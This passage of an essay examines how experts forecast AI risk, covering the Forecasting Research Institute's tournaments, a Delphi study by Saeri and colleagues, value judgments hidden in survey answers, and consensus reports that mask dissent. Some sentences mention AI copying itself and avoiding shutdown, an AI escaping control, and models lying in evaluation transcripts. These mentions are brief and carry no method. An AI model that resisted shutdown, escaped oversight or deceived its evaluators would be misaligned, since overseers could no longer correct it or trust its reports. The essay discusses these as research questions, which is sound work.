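Other forecasts depend on conditions that may never hold, in which case they will remain untested. The median expert puts the chance of the larger catastrophe by 2050 at 5% if AI progresses rapidly by 2030, and at 1% if progress is slow. A later survey, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered the benefits of rapid progress, including a ten-year rise in life expectancy.

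Research on biological weapons, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, has the same difficulty. To check a forecast of how much a safeguard reduces the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic, researchers would need to know how many epidemics would have happened without it. Even a decade with no epidemic would be weak evidence that the safeguard worked, because the yearly chance might have been small anyway.

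### The case against using existential-risk probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore these numbers. In their view, a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, none of which works for human extinction caused by AI. They don't object to forecasting existential risk as an academic exercise.

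Insurers estimate a driver's risk by counting accidents among similar drivers, known as a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human extinction from AI has no adequate reference class. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows whether anybody will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that choosing a reference class always involves judgment, but they think this case is so unlike anything in the past that an estimate would depend almost entirely on that judgment.

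Scientists can also calculate a probability from a theory they have good reason to trust. No asteroid has caused a global catastrophe in modern times, but physicists know how often small ones strike, and they can extrapolate to larger ones and estimate how much dust a given impact would raise. AI risk depends on inventions, companies and governments, for which there is no comparable model. Some researchers use comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computation human-level AI needs, but even a correct estimate wouldn't establish whether people could control such a system.

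That leaves personal judgment as the basis for a forecast. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record doesn't show whom to believe. An excellent election forecaster who predicted an alien landing wouldn't persuade anyone, because skill at forecasting elections wouldn't carry over. Extinction forecasts also take too long to check, and if extinction happened, no one would be alive to score them.

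Their most original point is that a habit of overestimating tiny risks is impossible to detect in practice. They imagine two forecasters who both know the exact probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two forecast different sets of events, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better logarithmic score, and around a trillion with the Brier score.

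This calculation overstates the difficulty. If both people forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out, and around 100,000 forecasts are enough under either rule. Checking only the low probabilities takes even fewer. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose real chance is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. If the real chance were 1%, the probability of seeing none would be only about 5%. But nobody has 300 comparable chances of human extinction to check, so the argument that nobody can score these forecasts depends mostly on the claim that there is no reference class.

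Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that existing risk estimates are too high. They think people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to enter the field, and they cite criticism that non-response biased the surveys of machine-learning authors. They add that unsure forecasters have a reason to aim high, because the logarithmic score infinitely penalizes anyone who assigns zero probability to something that happens. They set aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think those who want to restrict AI must prove their case.

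### Replies to the argument

Whatever a government does while it waits for better evidence implies a view of the risk. Suppose it could spend $10 billion to halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. Counting only money, that is worth doing if the chance of disaster is above 2%. A minister who declines to estimate the chance and doesn't spend the money has acted as if it were below 2%. The minister only needs a reason to think the chance is above or below 2%, not a precise estimate. If the measure cost $1 billion, the threshold would be 0.2%, and people who put the risk at 0.4% and 3% could agree on paying for it.

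Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that would help across a wide range of risk estimates, including a negligible risk. Governments can then adopt measures with small downsides without settling the dispute over the estimates, but they must still decide whether the risk justifies measures with large downsides. The two also say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. As a reader objected beneath the essay, that is hard to reconcile with their view that such risks are too uncertain to estimate, since uncertainty should weaken confident claims on both sides.

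Forecasts can also help people hold each other to account. Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, argued in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities let people track who predicts AI progress well, and that they complement written scenarios and other qualitative predictions. Two officials who both call a risk "serious" may mean 1% and 30%, and stating the numbers reveals the disagreement. This is a good reply to the suggestion that policymakers would do better without numbers, but either number could still be inaccurate.

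Forecasters have erred in both directions, which weakens the presumption that AI experts exaggerate. In 2022, forecasters greatly underestimated what language models would soon do. Narayanan and Kapoor advised readers who wanted to use the tournament's risk estimates to prefer the superforecasters', because earlier research had found that superforecasters outperform domain experts. The later check found no meaningful difference in accuracy between the two groups overall, and the domain experts' forecasts about AI were closer to what happened. But an expert who underestimated AI's ability in mathematics could have greatly overestimated the harm it would do.

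### From the next benchmark to the end of the century

Accurate short-term forecasts are useful evidence that a forecaster will do well on similar short-term questions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for AI milestones, provided the question measures something that matters. Someone who correctly predicted the past three years of coding progress deserves more attention when predicting the next year's. That record also has some bearing on long-term risk, because most arguments for catastrophe require AI to become very capable first.

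LEAP's answers suggest how much evidence about the speed of AI progress can change a risk estimate. Its median expert thinks rapid progress would raise the chance of catastrophe by 2050 from 1% to 5%. If those were the only two possible risk levels, someone who raised their estimate of the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60% would raise their overall risk estimate from 1.8% to 3.4%. No benchmark result could push that estimate above 5%. A fivefold effect also can't explain a gap like the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, where the concerned group put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

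The remaining disagreement is about what very capable systems would do, and how people and governments would respond. A good record of forecasting technology may be a poor guide to accuracy on those questions. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 scenario in which Daniel Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, written chains of reasoning and AI agents. The scenario's technical predictions mostly held up, but its political and cultural ones mostly didn't.

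An AI model matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's standard benchmark in July 2026. But the Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that four leading models gave probabilities ranging from 1.5% to 7.5% for an AI catastrophe by 2050. As with human forecasters, the models' success on ordinary questions can't show which answer is best. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that researchers still have to find out how quickly forecasting skill declines as questions become less ordinary.

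The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and domain experts at 9%. The results will let the Institute test whether people who forecast well over eight years hold different views about extinction from those who forecast less well, which the shorter-term questions could not establish.

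## Value judgments inside answers that look factual

A government can't act on a forecast until someone judges how bad the outcome would be and how much is worth giving up to prevent it. Evidence can inform those value judgments but can't settle them. Survey questions often require experts to give a forecast and a value judgment in a single answer.

Suppose a measure costs C and would prevent a loss L that otherwise has probability p. The expected loss without the measure is p × L, so the measure is worth taking if:

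p > C ÷ L

Three hypothetical experts are considering a rule that would delay the release of powerful AI models until outsiders have tested them. All three put the loss from a disaster at $1 trillion. Anna puts the cost of the rule at $50 billion. Ben puts it at $300 billion because he gives great weight to patients who would wait longer for new medicines. Clara puts it at $10 billion because she doesn't think companies' lost profits should count for much.

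| Expert | Chance of disaster (p) | Cost ÷ loss | Adopt the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10% | 5% | Yes |
| Ben | 10% | 30% | No |
| Clara | 2% | 1% | Yes |

In a survey with only one question, whether to adopt the rule, Anna and Clara would give the same answer, although Anna thinks a disaster is five times as likely as Clara does. Ben would disagree with them, although his forecast is the same as Anna's. If new evidence convinced all three that the chance of disaster was 3%, Anna would change her answer but Clara wouldn't. Arguing about the risk wouldn't bring Anna and Ben any closer on policy, because they already agree on how large it is.

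The ratio C ÷ L depends on both facts and values. Researchers can study how long the rule would delay new medicines, but they can't discover how much a year's delay matters compared with a smaller chance of disaster. The example assumes that the rule removes all of the risk. If the rule removed only a third of it, everyone's threshold would triple, and both Anna and Clara would oppose the rule.

### What organisers decide before anyone answers

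In their Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts how much harm AI risks might do, but not which measures would work or what those measures would cost. The panel therefore estimated p but not C. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that policymakers might respond differently to a catastrophic risk that nobody can reduce than to a moderate one that is easy to fix. The study's ranking shows which risks worry experts, but it can't show where a government should direct additional spending.

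Saeri and colleagues chose a five-year horizon as a compromise, short enough for experts to rely on visible trends and long enough for AI to change a lot. That is sensible for forecasting, but it leaves out harm to people in 2130, which some panelists may care about just as much. The scale also had no column for harm to animals or AI systems. A panelist who thought those harms were the most serious could say so in a comment but could hardly express it in a rating.

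The way organisers divide up the risks can change which one comes first. When experts picked up to three greatest concerns, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 22.1% chose disinformation and influence, and 21.6% chose "loss of consensus reality", meaning that people no longer share a common set of facts. Many readers would see the last two as parts of one problem. If the list had combined them, that option could easily have come first, with a share anywhere from 22.1% (if the same people chose both) to 43.7% (if nobody chose both).

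### One scale for deaths, dollars and democracy

To compare such different risks, the study needed a single scale of harm. It described each of its five levels for ten kinds of harm. These are the top three levels for three of those kinds:

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
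| Catastrophic | More than 1 million | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse, or authoritarian rule that becomes permanent |

Putting different harms on the same row implies that they are about equally bad. "Substantial" harm starts at one death or $1 million, and "severe" harm at about 100 deaths or $100 million, so at both levels a death counts for as much as $1 million. "Catastrophic" harm starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. An AI failure that cost investors $100 billion and killed nobody would therefore rank as worse ("catastrophic") than one that killed 900,000 people ("severe").

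Saeri and colleagues didn't intend to put a price on life, and they acknowledge the problem. Their first draft set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion. They raised it after six experts tested the survey, because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage every year. After the change, a $50 billion loss doesn't fit any level. They also suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million, and that agreeing on a better scale would take a separate Delphi study.

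The experts' comments show that they used the scale differently. One, writing about false information, thought global losses from scams were already "well above the catastrophic $20B level", a figure presumably reached by dividing $100 billion by five years. On that reading, ordinary fraud would add up to a catastrophe by 2030 without any single disaster. Another expert, writing about disinformation, looked mainly at the column on democracy. The panel's average for a risk can therefore combine one person's estimate of continuing fraud with another's estimate of a collapse of elections.

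These differences greatly affect how much it is worth spending, even when the forecast is the same. Pragmatic mitigations lowered the panel's mean probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about 9.5 percentage points. If a catastrophe means losing $100 billion, that reduction is worth up to $9.5 billion. If it means a million deaths, and a government values preventing each death at $10 million (roughly what US agencies use), the reduction is worth up to $950 billion.

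Experts also had to decide what to compare the harm with. One expert described a formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, making them less likely to get transplants and more likely to die waiting. The obvious alternative is an expensive blood test, which the same patients' insurance might not cover. The formula does harm compared with a perfect test, but it might do none compared with the care those patients would otherwise get. Which comparison to use depends partly on what the health system owes them.

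### "Safe", "existential" and "responsible"

Some words, most commonly "safe", contain a value judgment even in a factual question. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one out of 100,000 medical conversations, and people have 100 million such conversations with it a year. That makes 1,000 dangerous answers a year. Two experts can accept all these numbers and still disagree about whether the chatbot is safe, because one compares it with a good doctor and the other with having no doctor.

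"Existential risk" sounds more technical, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom's widely used definition includes the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential for "desirable future development". Cremer and Kemp (2021) object in *Democratising Risk* that this builds a contested view of the good life into the subject. Bostrom counts a failure to reach technological maturity, roughly the greatest control over nature that is physically possible, as a type of existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that a world where people lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress would then fall in the same class as extinction in a nuclear war.

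They think few people share the moral outlook behind this definition, and cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the view that only consequences make acts right or wrong. They accept that unpopularity doesn't make an outlook false. Their best suggestion is to study how likely extinction is separately from how bad it would be. An organiser can ask about a specific event, such as the world's population falling below a million. The organiser still has to choose the number, but everyone can see it, and people who disagree about which futures are desirable can answer the same question.

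"Responsible" is harder to fix. Saeri and colleagues defined an actor's responsibility for a risk as a combination of capability (whether it has the skills and resources to address the risk), causal influence (whether it contributes to the harm) and obligation (whether it should take the lead). Capability and causal influence are mostly factual, but obligation is a value judgment. Experts gave a single rating for all three, from 1 for "not at all responsible" to 5 for "primarily responsible".

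Two experts could agree about everything a cloud company can do and has done, yet score it differently. If the company could easily monitor what AI developers do on its computers but rarely contributes to any harm, an expert who thinks that the power to prevent harm creates a duty to do so might give it a 5. Another, who thinks that duties fall on those who cause harm, might give it a 2.

For most risks, the typical expert rated developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies (governments, regulators and standard-setters) at 4 or 5, and members of the public affected by AI at 2 or 3. In their comments, experts gave very different reasons. One compared developers to social media platforms, which the expert considered the best place to stop false information even though individuals share it. Another thought users should carry more of the responsibility, and compared developers to knife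 makers, who would end up selling blunt knives if they took the blame for stabbings. A privacy expert thought the companies that put AI into products were primarily responsible, because they decide what data to collect and how long to keep it.

Saeri and colleagues conclude that disagreement about who is vulnerable is "largely empirical", while disagreement about who is responsible is "largely normative", meaning that it concerns values. The comments broadly support this division, with some exceptions. On responsibility, one expert thought the panel had misunderstood how little developers can technically do to keep false information from spreading, which is a factual claim that research could test. On vulnerability, a security specialist objected to calling users highly vulnerable to attacks on AI systems. The specialist agreed that users suffer the consequences, but thought that only developers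 and the companies deploying AI are exposed to the attacks themselves. More data wouldn't settle that dispute, because it is about what "vulnerable" means.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher examined what a Delphi panel can do with values in a 1969 RAND paper, *Delphi and Values*. An organiser can ask panelists what they value, what they expect other people to value in future, or what people ought to value. Events could eventually confirm only the forecast of future values. When Dalkey's students revised their guesses about telephones in Africa, he could look up the number and see whether the group had improved. If a panel converges on the view that developers are responsible, organisers have nothing comparable to look up. The panelists may have noticed good moral arguments, or they may have moved towards the median for the usual social reasons.

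The ratings would have been much easier to interpret if Saeri and colleagues had asked about capability, causal influence and obligation separately, and they list not doing so as a limitation. If nearly everyone agreed that developers can address a risk and help to cause it, readers would know that the remaining disagreement was about whether developers are obliged to address it.

### How much proof is enough

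Experts also make a value judgment when they decide that the evidence for a claim is good enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

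Suppose two evaluators both think it 90% likely that a new AI model is harmless. One thinks approving a dangerous model would be three times as bad as holding back a harmless one, so she should approve any model she is more than 75% sure is harmless (3 ÷ 4). The other thinks it would be 99 times as bad, so he needs to be more than 99% sure before approving one (99 ÷ 100). She reports that the model is harmless, and he reports that nobody has shown it to be harmless. A reader who saw only the two verdicts would think they disagreed about how likely the model is to be harmless.

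Richard Jeffrey argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability, such as 90%, and let others decide what to do. The same hypothesis may matter to many decisions with different stakes, so no single standard of proof could suit them all. For example, evidence that a vaccine contains no live virus might be good enough for giving it to pets but too weak for giving it to children.

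The Delphi study followed Jeffrey's approach by asking for probabilities instead of asking whether a catastrophe would happen. Some value judgments remained, because somebody still had to define the levels. Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the claim that 90% is the right figure. That is true, but accepting that claim commits the scientist to much less than a yes or no does, especially if the answer is a range.

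In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas showed that similar choices arise long before anyone draws a conclusion, which is a more serious difficulty. In research on whether dioxins cause cancer, pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours raises more false alarms, while leaving them out misses more real harm. Douglas doesn't think values should replace evidence. Wanting dioxins to be harmless is no reason to believe they are, but the consequences of each kind of mistake can help to decide how to treat a doubtful slide.

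AI evaluators face the same problem when they read transcripts. Suppose a model clearly lies in 10 out of 200 conversations, and in another 30 it says something false that could be a lie or a mistake. The deception rate is 5% if the evaluator counts only the clear cases and 20% if they also count the doubtful ones. A panelist who sees only the 20% figure will probably treat it as a plain fact.

Gregor Betz, in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013), argued that scientists can avoid such choices by hedging. An evaluator could report that the model lied in 5% to 20% of conversations, depending on how the doubtful cases are counted. Hardly anyone would dispute that statement, however serious they think mistakes would be. This is good advice for a panel, and following it takes only one extra line. Hedging gets harder when a result depends on 50 small choices, because nobody can report every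 combination, and a range that covered all of them might be too wide to be useful. Organisers can at least hedge the two or three choices that change the answer most.

### From 10% to "intolerable"

Saeri and colleagues write that under "many" risk-governance frameworks, a 10% probability of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" and would probably trigger mandatory measures. In their conclusion, they write "most" instead of "many". The two documents they cite are both about dam safety in the United States, one from the Bureau of Reclamation and one about Army Corps of Engineers guidelines.

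The panel gave probabilities but never judged any risk to be intolerable. The researchers compared those probabilities with limits that public agencies had set for dams. Those limits are value judgments about how much danger people living below a dam should have to accept. Unlike the C ÷ L rule, they protect the people exposed even when reducing the risk would cost more than the expected damage. People who care mainly about total costs and benefits might reject such limits, while people who care mainly about the rights of those exposed might want stricter ones.

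There is still a good argument for the comparison. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year. It would be strange for a government to forbid a dam that has a much smaller chance of drowning a few hundred people, but accept a 2% yearly chance that AI will kill a million.

The argument is weaker for the financial threshold, because governments evidently tolerate risks that already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. Whether 10% is intolerable therefore depends on whether the experts were thinking of deaths or financial damage, and the published averages don't separate the two.

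### Where podcast guests part ways

Values can enter a panel's answers at many points, but that doesn't mean they explain most disagreement about AI. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to measure how much of that disagreement values explain. They extracted 1,943 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI from long interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, dating from April 2018 to March 2026.

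They used language models to break each argument into premises and sort the premises into five types: present or past facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions, and evaluations of what is good or bad. Two models did each step independently, and a third compared their work and made the final decision. The models then paired each optimistic argument on a topic with each pessimistic one and looked for premises that couldn't both be true. A "root" disagreement is one that would remain even if the two sides settled everything else.

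For existential risk, 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions produced 9,182 pairs of arguments by different people, of which 7,526 had conflicting conclusions. The table gives the average make-up of the root disagreements for this topic and two others.

| Root disagreement about | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
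| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Present or past facts | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% | 29.6% |
| Definitions | 4.0% | 0.2% | 10.4% |

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy typify the disagreement over existential risk. LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks people exaggerate the danger, while Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of superintelligent AI is impossible. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about the factual questions of whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

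Eugenia Kuyda, who makes an AI companion app, said that 80% of conversations with the app make users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman, who was discussing AI personas on dating sites, preferred real human contact, and his argument didn't depend on whether Kuyda's claim was true. The models classified all their disagreements as being about values.

The investor Ray Dalio and Sam Altman both expect AI to eliminate many jobs. Half of their root disagreements are about what will happen next, such as whether the gains will be widely shared. The other half are about whether a change that helps people on average but badly hurts some of them calls for urgent action. Dalio's conclusion was partly about policy, which may be why values played a larger part here than in most arguments about jobs.

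### How far to trust the percentages

People often leave their values unstated, so a study of what they said could easily miss them. Koçak and colleagues had the models infer premises that an argument needed but the speaker hadn't stated. These implicit premises made up 42.5% of evaluative premises, compared with about 5% of forecasts.

The main result would hold even if they had overlooked two root disagreements about values for every one they found. Values would then account for about 27% of the root disagreements about existential risk, up from 11%, but disagreements about cause and effect would still be the most common, at about 33%.

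Some disagreements about standards of proof may also be in the wrong row. The investor Marc Andreessen dismisses arguments for existential risk as untestable and states as a premise that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the danger, describes step by step how an AI system might escape. The models classified one of the two root disagreements between them as factual and the other as causal. But the two men also seem to want different amounts of evidence before taking a danger seriously, which is the problem Rudner raised. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their categories don't separate disputes about the world from disputes about what counts as good evidence.

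Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments for accuracy and accepted 196 without reservation. That is reassuring, but the students compared the arguments with summaries the models had written, not with the original conversations. They also didn't check whether the models had sorted the disagreements into the correct types. For existential risk, when both models found the same conflict, they gave it the same type about 85% of the time.

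The guests aren't a sample of AI experts either. One host chose them all, and he tends to ask technical and philosophical questions. Most of the pairs never debated each other, so nobody knows which disagreements a short conversation would have resolved. The thousands of pairs also come from a much smaller number of arguments, especially on relationships, where there were only 65 optimistic and pessimistic conclusions. Disagreements about values were somewhat more common on that topic than expected from the mix of premises, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

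A more basic limitation is that most of these arguments were about what AI will do. Anna and Ben agree about what AI will do and still disagree about the rule. A study of arguments about licensing, liability or a pause in development would probably find a larger share of disagreements about values, because people would also have to weigh the drawbacks of each policy.

### What months of argument changed

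Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, studied the same disagreement through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and to agree on what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people. Everyone in the concerned group was a specialist in the subject, while the sceptical group consisted mainly of superforecasters.

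The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered extinction and any collapse that kept the human population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years. This avoids the problem that Cremer and Kemp raised, because nobody had to judge which futures are desirable. After months of reading, discussion and forecasting, one group put the chance at 20% and the other at 0.12%, and neither had moved much towards the other.

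The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The participants expected the answer to close, on average, about 5% of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point out of 20. That average covers both possible answers, so one of them could have a larger effect. Even so, most of the disagreement concerned what would happen after 2030.

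The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. These figures cover a wider range of outcomes than the forecasts for 2100, so they don't show that the sceptics expect an existential catastrophe later. Still, people who seem completely opposed on one question can nearly agree on a related one. They might then disagree about policy because they value the distant future differently. Someone who cares little about it has less reason to act now to reduce a risk that may be centuries away.

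Adversarial collaborations outside AI can also leave beliefs unchanged. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in these projects said that beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of this last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did, without giving up either.

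Koçak and colleagues cite the collaboration as independent evidence that disputes about AI risk come from differing causal models and forecasts rather than moral conflict. It does support them on one point, that careful people can disagree enormously about the probability of an event that everyone defines in the same way and nobody wants. But the organisers asked for probabilities, which left little room for moral disagreement to appear. If they had asked whether governments should halt AI development, the answers might have shown different divisions, including some within each group.

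How much of the disagreement comes from values depends on the question. Values probably explain little of the disagreement over whether people will keep control of advanced AI, since almost everyone wants them to and the argument is about whether they can. They are likely to matter much more when the question is whether an AI companion is good for a lonely person, because people have different ideas of what a good relationship is. The same is likely true of who is responsible when AI does harm, because calling someone responsible implies that they had a duty. A panel's agreement that people may lose control of AI could rest mostly on forecasts. If the same panel agreed that governments should stop companies from building advanced AI, its members would also have had to decide how much they were willing to give up to prevent that loss of control.

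## How the search for agreement can hide dissent

A panel that has to publish one answer can reach it without anyone changing their mind. Suppose ten experts are writing a joint report on testing AI models before release. Six think governments should require a test of whether a model could escape human control. The other four think that no such test works yet and that a bad one would give false comfort.

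The ten panel members could drop the disputed item and publish only what they all support. They could recommend "appropriate testing", which only six of them take to include tests for loss of control. The chair could choose a wording, and the rest might accept it because they respect the chair or want to finish. Or the other four could keep quiet because they expect officials to ignore a divided panel. In each case, all ten sign the report, and readers can't tell that they split six to four.

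A consensus report can hide dissent without anyone lying, and leaving out contested items can be sensible. But if a panel considers 20 recommendations and publishes only the 12 it agrees on unanimously, readers can't tell whether it rejected the other eight, split over them or ran out of time. The report could reduce this ambiguity by listing the eight, which would take half a page.

### The geneticists and the bomb tests

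In 1955, with the public alarmed by fallout from hydrogen bombs, the US National Academy of Sciences asked a committee made up mostly of geneticists what radiation would do to future generations. In *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), the philosopher and historian of biology John Beatty examined how the committee reached its answer.

The members agreed that radiation causes mutations, that most mutations with a noticeable effect are harmful, and that even the smallest dose adds some. They disagreed about how much harm a given dose would do to a human population, and about whether anyone could calculate it. Hermann Muller, who had won a Nobel Prize for showing that X-rays cause mutations, thought that nearly every harmful mutation eventually causes a death or prevents a birth, even if its effects are mild. On that view, counting mutations is a good way to measure the damage. Sewall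 Wright, one of the founders of population genetics, doubted that such a count could measure the harm mutations do to society.

In their June 1956 report, the members recommended that people's reproductive organs should receive, on average, no more than 10 roentgens (a unit of radiation exposure) from man-made sources by the age of 30. They had not agreed on an estimate of harm from which to derive that number. According to Beatty, they presented a united front because they feared that officials might stop treating geneticists as the authorities on the subject if they argued in public.

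The report had a large effect. Within about two years, American and international radiation-protection bodies had tightened their limits, partly because of concern about genetic damage. The disagreement still became public. Scientists argued about fallout at congressional hearings in 1957, and the Academy's 1960 follow-up report included Wright's own appraisal of the genetic effects.

The limit may well have been sensible, since people can have good but different reasons for the same precaution. But officials couldn't tell how much further precautions were worth. Suppose a shielding programme costs $100 million, and one geneticist expects it to prevent 5,000 serious birth defects while another expects it to prevent 50. The cost per case prevented is $20,000 on the first estimate and $2 million on the second. An official who knows only that both geneticists support a limit of 10 roentgens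 doesn't know that they would probably disagree about the programme.

### Sea level without the moving ice

In its 2007 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projected that sea level would be 18 to 59 centimetres higher in the 2090s than in the last two decades of the twentieth century. The range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea. Satellites had recently shown some glaciers speeding up, but the computer models of the time couldn't reproduce this, and scientists disagreed about what it meant for the coming century.

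The IPCC disclosed the omission, explaining that the published literature gave no basis for including the full effect. It wrote that faster flow might add 10 to 20 centimetres to the top of the range if it grew in line with warming, and that a larger increase could not be ruled out. But the range was easier to repeat than these caveats. The top of the range was also lower than the 88 centimetres in the 2001 report, partly because the IPCC had calculated it differently. A hurried reader could conclude that the danger had shrunk, when scientists had become less sure how large it was.

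In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues criticised the omission and argued that panels seeking agreement often set aside or play down the processes that scientists understand least. Five years later, in *The Rapid Disintegration of Projections*, Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Oppenheimer used interviews and IPCC documents to give a more complicated explanation. IPCC authors had agreed in 2001 about the future of the West Antarctic ice sheet. New observations then undermined that agreement, and the way the IPCC chose and organised its writing groups made it harder to reach another. The pursuit of consensus was only part of the cause, because the IPCC authors also had a real gap in their knowledge and no agreed way to quantify it.

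Bommasani accepts that consensus can work this way. The IPCC tends to emphasise expected outcomes with numerical estimates, because its authors can agree on those, and this may draw attention away from extreme possibilities. He adds that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A panel that published only its agreed findings about AI could therefore leave out loss of control, whether the danger is negligible or enormous.

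### One sentence, many reasons

On 18 November 2026, the day before shares in the AI company Anthropic began trading, the Center for AI Safety and a large group of public figures released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They also accuse it of using safety as branding, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to gain power. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

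The organisers advertised how little the signers have in common. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls them a "rare coalition". Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) quotes the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, as saying that they "disagree on almost everything". The list includes Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Roman Yampolskiy, who defends the expertise of safety researchers, signed alongside Émile Torres, who traces their movement's ideas to eugenics. Many of the other signers, including mathematicians, novelists and a former prime minister of Nepal, are not AI specialists.

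The website lists the signers' names and job titles but not their reasons. One signer, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized the company separately, under the username So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He points out that the leaders of AI companies admit there is a sizable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity, and defend building them by saying they can do it more safely than their competitors. Soares isn't sure what the right course is in that situation, but he thinks anyone who takes on building such machines has an even greater duty to try to change the situation. Someone who wants AI built faster could hardly sign for that reason, though he might sign because he thinks a company that stresses the dangers of AI will persuade governments to shut out its competitors.

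Suppose that of every 100 people who signed the statement, 40 think nobody should be building superintelligence, 35 think Anthropic wants rules that would hurt its rivals, and 25 think its warnings are mostly marketing. All 100 accept the statement's conclusion, but no majority agrees on why. If a government took the statement as support for halting work on self-improving AI, it could find that 60 of the 100 opposed a halt.

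People who disagree about regulation could both sign the statement, because "self-serving regulation" could mean rules that are too strict for small competitors or rules that are too weak for Anthropic. Constantin reports that the Center's own complaint is that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, but a signer who opposes those bills could still endorse the phrase.

Agreement from opposed premises can be good evidence for a conclusion. If it is reckless to race to build self-improving AI when the danger is real, and misleading to sell shares on the strength of an imaginary danger, then Anthropic is at fault whether or not the danger is real. But the second argument shows only that the company misleads people, not that it is unsafe. A sceptic about the danger needs some other reason to conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company", and the list doesn't show how many of the signers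 have one.

The signers also did not compare Anthropic's safety with that of its rivals, which the statement's introduction describes as racing too. Outside the statement, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the most likely company to "get everyone killed". That claim is much stronger, and the 1,000 signatures don't support it.

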